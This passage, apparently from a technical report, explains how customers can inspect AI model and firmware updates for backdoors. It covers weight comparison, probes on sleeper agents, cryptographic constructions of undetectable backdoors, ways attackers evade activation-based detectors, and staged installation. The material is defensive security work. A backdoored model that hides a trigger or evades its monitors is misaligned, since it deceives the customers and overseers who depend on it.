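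The two models' outputs can still be compared after a full retraining, as long as both models use the same vocabulary. But the new model will differ from the old one on thousands of subjects, mostly for good reasons, so a backdoor could be hard to pick out. Even a large fine-tune could cause this problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran tests in which 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples activated the backdoor, and they acknowledge that a backdoor in a large legitimate update might not appear among the strongest directions.

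A vendor could make the comparison much easier by providing intermediate checkpoints. The customer could then examine several small changes instead of one large one, but would have to trust the earliest checkpoint.

### When the reference model has the same backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base model was clean. As with the poisoned checkpoints described earlier, subtraction cancels out a backdoor that both models contain. If W₀ is a clean model, P is the change that planted the backdoor, and F is the vendor's latest fine-tuning, then

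ΔW = (W₀ + P + F) − (W₀ + P) = F.

Further clean fine-tunes of the same base model don't help, because they all contain P as well.

A customer can reduce this risk by keeping several old versions. If someone planted the backdoor in version 3, comparing version 5 with version 4 will miss it, but comparing version 5 with version 2 might reveal it. Comparing with an older version also shows more legitimate changes, so the customer has more differences to explain. If the vendor built every version on the same poisoned base model, the customer needs a reference from a different source, and subtracting weights will probably not work.

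### Examining the suspect file alone

Without a reference model, a customer who measures a matrix's norm cannot tell whether the result is unusually high. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need a reference model, but it has to run the model it is scanning. Methods that use only the weights have much less information to work with.

A language model might in principle be able to read the weights for signs of a backdoor. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues examined whether a frontier model could identify what a fine-tuned model had learned to do by reading its weights. According to Khilar, it could not. Khilar also cites a 2025 study in which a model trained specifically to interpret weight changes recovered none of 100 triggers. For now, a customer shouldn't treat a language model's favourable assessment of a weights file as evidence that the file is clean.

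Sparse autoencoders can work on a single model, since they need only its activations. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained them on Gaperon, a family of French and English models in which the developers had planted harmless backdoors. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make Gaperon continue an English text in French. In the 8-billion-parameter version, some of the autoencoders' features separated prompts containing a trigger from other text almost perfectly.

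Many of these features responded to the trigger without controlling the model's output, so switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream had more effect, and activating one could make the model switch to French on up to 95 per cent of prompts without the trigger. A customer who finds a feature that responds to a strange phrase should therefore switch it on and off to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

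Antoun and colleagues found the features by running prompts with triggers they already knew. A customer who didn't know the triggers would have to pick out these features from thousands of others, most of which respond to harmless things. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use such features to find unknown triggers. Khilar reports that this worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed on realistic ones. The method may also be hard to scale. Antoun and colleagues tried it on a 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, but the autoencoders didn't train reliably and further attempts would have cost too much.

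An earlier and much simpler approach used linear probes. In 2024 Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid recorded a sleeper agent's activations as it answered yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation to get a direction. The dot product of that direction with the model's activations on a new prompt predicted whether the model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that their training method might have made the sleeper agents unusually easy to catch.

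Later work gives reasons for that caution. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that a tester needs some idea of the bad behaviour to write the questions, and that attackers who expect a defence based on activations can evade it. Evasion sometimes makes a model less capable, though. Khilar cites an experiment in which hiding the activations made a model worse at writing database queries. Antoun and colleagues report that in Gaperon, the signal from the French trigger passed through parts of the activations that ordinary probes for language had missed.

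A probe also reacts only when the backdoor is activated, so it doesn't help testers find the trigger. Before installation, it can help a tester who happens to try the trigger but misses a subtle payload, such as a security flaw in a long program. A probe may be more useful after the customer installs the update, because it can then check every real request, including one from an attacker who knows the trigger.

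## Which backdoors can escape every inspection of a model file?

A better detector might avoid the weaknesses of those described so far. For example, Khilar's token-scoring method missed backdoors trained against its formula, but a tester could change the formula. For some kinds of model, however, cryptographers have shown that an attacker could build a backdoor that defeats every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

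### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

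To define undetectability, let M be a model from honest training and M′ a model with a backdoor. Both vary from run to run, because training uses random numbers. A test T examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The test's advantage is

Adv(T) = |Pr[T(M′) = 1] − Pr[T(M) = 1]|.

A test that flags 90 per cent of backdoored models and 5 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, the difference between the two rates. If it flags both equally often, its advantage is 0 and its result doesn't help the customer tell them apart. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

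The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that read all the weights. Both definitions depend on what counts as honest training, and several of the results below depend heavily on that choice.

### Using a digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor relies on digital signatures, which vendors also use to protect their updates. The attacker adds a component to the model that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component produces the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, the original model answers.

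A tester who can only query the model has to find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. They differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding one would require forging a signature. Such a tester therefore can't detect the backdoor as long as secure signatures exist. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

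This works for any model. Someone who has recorded many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, just as someone who has seen many of a vendor's signatures can't sign a new file. After an attack, a customer could block the inputs it recorded, but the attacker could easily produce more.

A customer who has the weights may be able to find the signature-checking component. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it from someone reading the model, although they show that for some signature schemes it would need only about four layers. An analyst who recognised it still couldn't trigger the backdoor, but an unexplained signature checker inside a loan model is reason enough to refuse the model. The result therefore matters most to customers who rent access to a model and never receive the file.

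### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. A model using Random Fourier Features, a method from 2007, has one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. It makes a yes-or-no decision with the formula

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))),

where x is the input, the vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

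The attacker chooses a secret vector k and generates each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), adding k to an input reverses the sign of almost every term in the sum, so the total changes sign and the decision flips. This happens whatever weights the training produces, so the attacker can run the agreed training program on the customer's own data and interfere only with the random number generator.

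Anyone who knew k could easily detect the tampering, because the vectors gᵢ fall into evenly spaced bands along that direction instead of following a smooth bell curve. The bands blur together along almost any other direction, so the vectors look random. Researchers had already proved that distinguishing such vectors from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on the same kind of problem, so an efficient detector for this backdoor would undermine that encryption.

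The backdoor has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker adds the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key, k. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key may give the attacker little advantage over anyone else who wants to manipulate the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the same model.

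In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, built the backdoor with two ordinary numerical libraries for Python. This shows that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic software. The team also compared the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models and found no evidence of a difference. That comparison adds little to the case for undetectability, because standard statistical tests don't cover every efficient test, and most of the experiments used an approximation of the distribution in the proof.

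Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can catch every backdoor in a classifier. A test can still catch many of the backdoors that attackers are likely to use, so their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions is broader than what they proved.

### Extensions to larger models

A network with one random hidden layer is far simpler than the models vendors sell, so later researchers have tried to study models closer to those. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, study models that a vendor has deliberately made unreadable. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edit trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers but keep the first one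 random. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, look for directions inside a trained network that an attacker could exploit without adding foreign structure.

| Work | Models covered | What it assumes | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures (black-box) | Any | One-way functions exist | Not in the original paper |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features (white-box) | One hidden layer with random weights | Lattice problems, or a problem called sparse PCA, are hard | Yes, for Fourier features |
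| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network that the vendor obfuscates; language models under a further assumption | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes, in nine configurations |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Nothing for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the attacker's advantage | Small demonstration on clothing images |
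| Eggen and colleagues | Modern trained networks | A conjecture that the statistical test needed is intractable | Yes, on image classifiers |

**Obfuscated networks.** Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs of similar size do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. If a model has a signature-based backdoor, an inspector with black-box access, who can only query the model, would have to forge a signature to find a trigger. Obfuscating the model extends this protection to white-box access, where the inspector can also read the weights.

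Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that obfuscation alone could give white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that honest vendors also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets, so the customer has to compare one unreadable model with another. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. A customer can also avoid these backdoors by refusing obfuscated models, since the result doesn't cover ordinary weights files.

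Choudhary and colleagues' attack on pretrained image classifiers relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The problem is to tell pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one secret direction involving only a few coordinates. In a layer with 512 inputs, the direction might involve 22 of them, which can be chosen in about 2 × 10³⁸ ways. The attack makes small changes to the weights along such a direction and covers them with random noise.

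A pretrained model complicates the proof because nobody knows the full range of weights that honest training could have produced. The researchers therefore compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the noise but no backdoor. They argue that any sound detector has to pass this copy because its answers are practically the same as the original's. In the experiments, the copy and the original agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of inputs.

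A customer can also use detectors that aren't sound in that sense. If it had the original weights, it would see that someone had added noise to particular parts of the file, and it could refuse the file without proving that the noise hid anything.

The experiments also fall short of the theory because the backdoor can noticeably reduce accuracy. ResNet-18, a common image network, classified 86.8 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, both in its original form and with the noise alone. With the backdoor, its accuracy averaged 78.3 per cent, so an accuracy test would often have distinguished networks with the backdoor from those without it. The proof applies as layers become very large, and the layers in ResNet-18 were apparently too small. The backdoor was much better hidden in a vision transformer, a newer design, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent.

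Three published detectors did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12 across the nine configurations. The researchers trained ten models per configuration, so chance alone could produce a figure of about that size. The attack was less reliable on harder tasks, working on at least 93 per cent of triggered photographs but only 61 to 75 per cent of triggered traffic signs.

**Statistical undetectability.** The results above assume that the tester has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues drop that assumption for the test itself. Their networks first compress n input numbers into m using a fixed random matrix A. The attacker picks a secret vector z, then generates A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input x barely changes the output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

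Clean random matrices also have vectors like z, but nobody can find them efficiently. A search with unlimited computing power would find such a vector in both clean and backdoored models, so finding one doesn't show that a model is backdoored. The researchers show that no test, however powerful, can distinguish the two with an advantage much greater than √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

This backdoor gives the attacker less control than the others, because it produces two very different inputs with nearly the same output but doesn't let the attacker choose that output. It could still be harmful in a system that matches faces or looks for banned images, where an attacker might want one picture to pass for another.

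In their demonstration, the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For those sizes √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and the researchers leave a precise estimate for later work. In a separate test on single matrices, the planted vector was hundreds of millions of times better than any vector that three search algorithms found. But they acknowledge that a vector this extreme makes the matrix statistically distinguishable from one without a planted vector, although perhaps only by a test too slow to run.

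Eggen and colleagues come closest to covering the modern networks that people use, but they only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable. They suggest that some directions a network learns naturally may be indistinguishable from ones an attacker could exploit. If so, a customer would have no foreign structure to look for.

None of the implemented white-box constructions in the table covers a language model. A customer who receives an ordinary language model can therefore conclude only that no general theorem rules out an undetectable backdoor, not that one is likely.

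### Can a defender reconstruct a poisoned backdoor?

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) seems to contradict this work. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only by poisoning its training data. The attacker chooses a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 if not, and labels m training examples accordingly. If the attack succeeds, the trained model produces the payload on new inputs that satisfy V and behaves normally on others. The training process has therefore learned V from m labelled examples.

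A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training process and learn V too. So poisoning can't plant a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples, such as a secure signature check. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the same labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used a secret rule to decide which lists were triggers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers and a rule that depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model told triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy. A defender with the same amount of data reached 85 to 93 per cent. With a rule that combined all 16 positions using secret multipliers, the model and the defender were both about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing.

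The models had memorised most of the training examples for the harder rule, reaching 82 to 87 per cent accuracy on them, but couldn't apply the rule to new examples. An attacker may not need a general rule, because one memorised secret phrase is enough for an attack. A defender who saw that phrase could block it, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't help anyone find it beforehand.

The two lines of work are compatible. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the random numbers or edits the model directly, and ask whether a tester can tell that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko considers an attacker who can do neither, and asks whether someone who already has examples of the backdoor's triggers can work out the rule behind them. A customer deciding whether to install an update normally has no such examples. Working out the rule is more useful after an attack, when the customer has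 recorded some triggers and wants to block others of the same kind.

One of Kaneko's experiments puts the defender closer to the customer's position. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. A search program used the weights to propose likely triggers, and the defender labelled each one by running the model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples. The search program was given the exact payload, which a customer wouldn't know.

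An attacker who can only slip documents into a vendor's training data can't plant a backdoor with the kind of cryptographic protection Kaneko defines. Planting one requires control of the training code, the random numbers or the finished weights, which usually means an insider or a serious intrusion. However, Kaneko's definition excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, so the theorem doesn't cover every attack on training data.

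### Verifying how the vendor trained the model

If a test can't tell a clean file from a backdoored one, the customer can ask for evidence of how the vendor trained the model. Reproducible builds serve a similar purpose for compiled software.

The attacker plants the backdoor in Random Fourier Features by changing only the random numbers, so confirming the code and data isn't enough. To make the random numbers trustworthy, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one is honest.

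The vendor should publish hashes of its code, data and settings before it receives the random seed, the starting value from which a program generates all its other random numbers. A vendor that saw the seed first could adjust its code or data to suit the seed. After the vendor trains the model, an auditor repeats the training from the same seed and compares the result with the vendor's file.

Repeating the whole process would cost roughly as much as training the model did. Instead, the vendor could save checkpoints, and the auditor could repeat a random sample of the stretches of training between them. This would probably expose a vendor that departed from its stated method throughout, but would probably miss a single edit. If the vendor tampered with one stretch out of 1,000 and the auditor repeated 50, the auditor would have a 5 per cent chance of catching it. The auditor must also either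 use software that performs the arithmetic in exactly the same order or allow for small rounding differences, in which a vendor might hide changes.

A cryptographic proof of computation would let the vendor show that it ran the agreed program, so the customer wouldn't have to repeat the training. The customer could check the proof quickly, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself.

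They also raise the deeper problem that verification works well when the customer specifies the training and only rents computers to run it, but an AI vendor usually chooses the data and the method. The customer would then learn only that the vendor had followed its own plan. If the plan included poisoned data, the verified model would contain the backdoor. Verified training does prevent the vendor from manipulating the random numbers or editing the weights directly, which the cryptographic constructions rely on, so an auditor could concentrate on the data and code.

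### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer can also use a model in a way that would stop a backdoor from working, without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of each input, runs the model on them and averages the answers. If the trigger changes an input much less than the noise does, the averages for the original and triggered inputs will be nearly the same, so the loan applicant who changed the last few digits of the amount would gain nothing.

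This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker built the backdoor, but the customer has to choose how much noise to add. Too much noise makes the model inaccurate, and an attacker who knows the amount can use a larger trigger or one that still works after some of it has been altered. The method suits numerical inputs such as images better than text. For text, a customer could have another model paraphrase each prompt. This would probably disrupt a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it wouldn't stop one activated by a topic and could damage prompts that contain code.

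Further training on clean data can also disrupt a backdoor, but attackers can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A customer who fine-tuned such a model would notice that it hadn't changed, but an attacker might be able to avoid this by protecting only the part containing the backdoor.

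Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors had no such protection, but the effect of fine-tuning still varied widely. When they trained each model further on 1 per cent of the original training data, the attack's success rate fell from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent in one network for traffic signs, but stayed at 99 per cent or higher in two of the three networks for photographs. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without identifying them. Goldwasser and others have continued this work under the name "oblivious defense", which Kaneko describes as the natural response when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger.

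### Backdoors that are only partly in the file

All of this work assumes that the whole backdoor is in the model file. A file can also pass inspection because it contains only part of the backdoor, and the rest comes from the hardware or from something the customer does later. Three attacks show different ways to do this.

HAMLOCK splits a backdoor between the model and a tampered chip, so detectors that examine only the model miss it. With BadBone, a pretrained model can appear clean on delivery but have a working backdoor after it is customised. Weight2Shell exploits small numerical differences between devices, so the same weights can behave normally on one device and harmfully on another.

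Checking the model's hash wouldn't expose any of these attacks. Even a perfect inspection of the weights on a test machine would miss harmful behaviour that appears only after customisation or on other hardware. The customer needs to test the whole system as it will be deployed.

### Comparing the final model on different hardware

The customer can do this by running the final model on its own accelerators and comparing the results with an independent implementation. The check has four steps:

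1. Finish all the customisation first, including fine-tuning, adding adapters and storing the weights at lower precision. Any earlier content checks should be repeated on the result.
2. Run the model on the accelerators, drivers and settings that the customer will use in service, and record the score it gives each possible next token.
3. Run the same file on a different maker's chip, with different software. An ordinary processor is slow but may be enough for a sample. A second card of the same model isn't a good choice, since it could have the same backdoor.
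4. Compare the scores at each position, giving both systems the same preceding text. Otherwise, one harmless difference early in an answer could lead to two completely different answers.

The scores will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 16-bit floating point, a common format for AI models, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. Accelerators split long sums among thousands of small circuits, and different designs add the pieces in different orders.

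The customer can measure how large these ordinary differences are by running a trusted model of similar design on the same two systems. If the scores never differ by more than t between the systems, the two can prefer different next tokens only when the top two scores are within 2t of each other. For example, if t is 0.05 and the top scores are 12.40 and 12.37, rounding could explain a different choice. If the top scores are 12.40 and 9.10, rounding couldn't explain it, and the customer should look for another cause.

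A tolerance leaves room for attacks that exploit rounding, since each difference may look ordinary. The customer should also let both systems finish their answers independently and compare what they do. Different wordings of the same answer are normal, but if one system writes a summary and the other tries to run a command, the customer should investigate, even if the scores were nearly tied where the answers diverged. The customer should also repeat the test for each type of accelerator it uses and after changes to drivers or settings, which can alter the rounding.

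The comparison can't find a backdoor that is entirely in the weights, because both systems will reproduce it. It can also miss one that depends on the hardware if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. The customer can improve the odds by continuing the comparison after installation on a random sample of real requests. If it rechecks 1 per cent of them, an attacker who uses the trigger once will almost certainly escape, but one who uses it 300 times has about a 5 per cent chance of never being sampled (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

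## How should test results decide whether a signed update is installed?

No content check can prove that an update is harmless, but its result can raise or lower the estimated likelihood of a backdoor. How much the estimate changes depends on how likely a backdoor was before the check, what share of real backdoors the check detects, and how often it flags a clean update.

### What a clean scan changes

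Nobody knows how many signed model updates contain a backdoor, but suppose 1 in 1,000 do. A million updates would then include 1,000 with backdoors. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's scanner found 87.8 per cent of the fixed-output sleeper agents and raised no false alarms. At those rates, it would find 878 of the 1,000 backdoors and miss 122. The remaining 999,122 updates would pass the scan, and about 1 in 8,200 of them would have a backdoor.

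For a starting probability p, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the general formula is

P(backdoor | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

When p and f are small, this is close to p(1 − d). A clean scan with d = 0.878 therefore divides the probability by about eight, whether the customer started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

The detection rate is the least certain number here. The test included only 41 models, so the true rate for backdoors of that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 95 per cent. At 74 per cent, an update that passed the scan would still have about a 1 in 3,800 chance of containing a backdoor.

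A bigger uncertainty is how many attackers would use that type of backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context. If it cannot detect half of the plausible backdoors and finds 87.8 per cent of the rest, its overall detection rate is 43.9 per cent. It would then miss 561 of the 1,000 backdoors, and a clean result would lower the probability only to about 1 in 1,800.

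### What an alarm means

If the scanner has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it will flag 49,950 of the 999,000 clean updates along with the 878 backdoored ones. Only 1.7 per cent of the flagged updates will have a backdoor.

The same alarm would be much more likely to be right in a typical experiment, because researchers plant backdoors in so many of the models. In one set of language models that Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report, about half had a backdoor. In a set like that, an alarm from this scanner would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

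Microsoft's team saw no false alarms on its 13 clean models, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a model that triggered an alarm would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

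An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate before deciding. Suppose analysts examine every flagged update, confirm 90 per cent of the real backdoors, and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the false alarms. They would confirm about 790 real backdoors and 500 clean models, so a confirmed alarm would be right about 61 per cent of the time. If the analysts can trigger a harmful behaviour on demand, the customer should refuse the update even if nobody planted the behaviour.

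### Why several clean scans may add little

Two scanners that each miss 12.2 per cent of backdoors would together miss 1.5 per cent if their misses were independent. Two clean results would then lower the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 67,000. But if both scanners miss the same models, the probability after two clean results is 1 in 8,200, the same as after one.

Microsoft's comparison suggests that some models are harder for every scanner. BAIT, ICLScan and Microsoft's scanner all scored lowest on the DeepSeek-Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, although BAIT did not finish on one other model family. In the DeepSeek-Qwen models, Microsoft's scanner missed 33 per cent of the backdoors and BAIT missed 57 per cent. If these misses were independent, about 19 per cent of the backdoors would get past both scanners, but the share could be as high as 33 per cent.

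Shared blind spots set a firmer limit. If none of the customer's scanners can detect the triggers of half the plausible backdoors, no number of clean results can lower the probability of a backdoor below about 1 in 2,000. Each extra scanner also adds false alarms. Three scanners that each flag 5 per cent of clean models would together flag up to 15 per cent.

Combining methods that use different evidence is more promising. Haselhorst and colleagues used their activation-based method to score the 512 texts that their Harry Potter model had generated. The only text related to the backdoor ranked second, and a search for repeated strings would have missed it. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an analyst would still have had to recognise the useful one.

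### A procedure for firmware

A customer should write down what will stop an installation before it sees any results, because people find it easier to explain away a warning when a deadline is close. For firmware, the checks can run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Verify the vendor's signature, and look for the file's hash in the vendor's list of releases or transparency log.
2. Read the security version number and find out whether installing the update will prevent a return to the current version.
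3. Look for outside evidence about this exact file, such as a matching rebuild from source or a published review that gives its hash.
4. Compare the update with the installed version and account for every changed function.
5. Run the update on an isolated card and log its network traffic and its access to the host's memory.
6. Install it on a few machines, then on more.

The customer should end the process immediately if the signature fails or the hash is missing from the log. They should also stop if nobody can explain a mismatch between the rebuild and the vendor's file, if the update removes a security check, or if the card reads memory it doesn't need. The customer can stop for any of these reasons without proof that anyone meant harm.

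An analyst who did not run the original check should examine each alarm. The vendor should have a chance to explain it, but the analyst should test the explanation. For example, if the vendor blames a new compiler for a changed function, it can supply a build from the old compiler, and the difference should disappear if the explanation is right.

The customer should repeat all six steps for each release and occasionally compare the newest version with one from a year or two earlier to catch a backdoor spread over several releases.

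### A procedure for model weights

For weights, the customer has to test the model in the form it will use:

1. Verify the signature on the whole bundle of files, and confirm that the signer is the one the customer expected.
2. Finish any fine-tuning, add any adapters and reduce the precision of the weights if necessary. Run all the remaining checks on the result.
3. Give the model realistic tasks in an isolated environment, with real tools, fake credentials and several different dates. Log every tool call.
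4. Scan for triggers. If the vendor made the update by fine-tuning the previous version, compare the two sets of weights as well.
5. Compare the model's answers on the customer's accelerators with its answers on a different maker's hardware.
6. Release it to a small group of users first.

If the model makes a tool call that the task did not need, or if a phrase or subject reliably makes it do something harmful, the installation should stop until someone explains the behavior.

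When a scanner reports a possible trigger, an analyst should try it on new prompts, on the previous version of the model and on an unrelated model. If all three models react the same way, the phrase may be an ordinary jailbreak. If only the vendor's two versions react, the backdoor may be older than the update, and the customer has to investigate the model it already uses.

The customer should rerun all the tests after any change to the weights. After a change to the driver or hardware settings, repeating the fifth step and a sample of the third may be enough. The customer should also keep some test prompts private and replace them regularly, since a vendor that knew them could train a model to pass.

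A customer that can't resolve an alarm but badly needs the model could try to remove the suspected backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports some success with targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activations. The customer doesn't need to know the trigger to use this method, but can't easily confirm that it has removed an unknown backdoor.

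### Requiring a second signature

A customer can enforce its decision by making devices refuse any update it hasn't signed. It can also involve an independent reviewer. Under a two-of-three rule, the vendor, customer and reviewer each hold a key, and a device installs an update only if at least two of them have signed it.

Requiring signatures from two of three keys works well against key theft. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the thefts are independent, their chance of stealing at least two is about 0.03 per cent (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), compared with 1 per cent if devices accept the vendor's signature alone. The rule also lets updates continue if one signer is unavailable.

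The rule is weaker against a backdoor in the vendor's own release. The vendor has already signed the file, so it needs only one more signature, from either the customer or the reviewer. If each independently has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the backdoor, at least one will approve the file 36 per cent of the time. Requiring both signatures would cut this to 4 per cent, but either party could then hold up an urgent update.

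As a compromise, the customer could require the vendor's signature and apply the two-of-three rule to people outside the vendor, such as the customer's security team and two reviewers. If each has the same 20 per cent chance of missing the backdoor, at least two would miss it about 10 per cent of the time. This again assumes that their mistakes are independent, so the approvers should not all rely on the same scanner.

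Caliptra supports part of this through an optional owner key, a feature CHIPS Alliance describes as "dual signature verification". The chip has no two-of-three rule, but the owner can store the key in a hardware security module, a device that protects keys, and set the module to sign only after two of three people approve. The chip then checks only one owner signature.

It is unclear which accelerators on sale let customers use this feature. A chip can contain Caliptra without its maker giving buyers a way to set the owner key, and the Open Compute Project's requirements encourage customer signatures but do not mandate them. Before buying, a customer should ask to see the accelerator reject firmware that only the vendor has signed. The customer should also ask whether the signature check covers all of the chip's firmware or only Caliptra's.

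A customer that rents accelerators usually can't hold the owner key, because the cloud company owns the devices. Ownership can change when someone resells a device. *Ownership Transfer*, from OpenTitan, another open root-of-trust project, describes how a device verifies a signed endorsement of new owner keys before storing them. The endorsement can be limited to one device, so nobody can use it to take over others.

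### Installing in stages

Installing an update on a few machines first limits the damage if it is faulty. CrowdStrike learned this from an update that nobody had tampered with. On 19 July 2024, the company released a routine configuration file for its Windows security software, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

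The Hacker News (2024) attributes the crash mainly to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The new type of file used 21 inputs, but the program that read it received only 20 and crashed Windows when it tried to read the 21st. CrowdStrike's validation software had missed the error. Earlier files of this type had worked because none of them depended on the missing input.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often needed manual repair. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a few hundred machines and waited an hour, it would almost certainly have seen the crashes. It later promised to start with a small "canary" group, add machines in stages, and monitor each stage more closely (CrowdStrike,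 2024).

Many customers could already delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software, but that setting didn't apply to configuration files, so a customer should check that its own rollout stages cover every kind of update a vendor can send. After the outage, the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) and two US agencies published guidance recommending that software makers use well-defined phases for "all code and configuration changes".

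For an accelerator fleet, the canary group should include every card model and every important type of job. If an update fails on 5 per cent of machines, a random group of 50 would miss the problem about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). A group of 50 identical machines could miss it every time if the failure affects only other card models.

Staging matters even more for firmware with a version counter, because the customer may not be able to restore the old firmware on a faulty canary card. If the update raises the counter from 4 to 5, the customer has to wait for a new release numbered 5 or higher. Machines that haven't installed the update can keep working, though they still have whatever vulnerability it was meant to fix.

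A canary group is much less likely to reveal a backdoor than to reveal a crash, because the attacker can choose not to trigger the backdoor. A staged rollout mainly gives the customer and other users time to examine the file before it is on every machine. For example, a two-week pause would have outlasted SUNBURST's initial delay, but someone would still have had to notice its network traffic.

### How long can an update wait?

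While the customer examines an update, attackers can exploit the vulnerabilities it fixes. Governments have been shortening the time they allow for fixing the most serious ones, partly because AI helps attackers work faster. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued a directive that ranks vulnerabilities in federal agencies' systems by risk.

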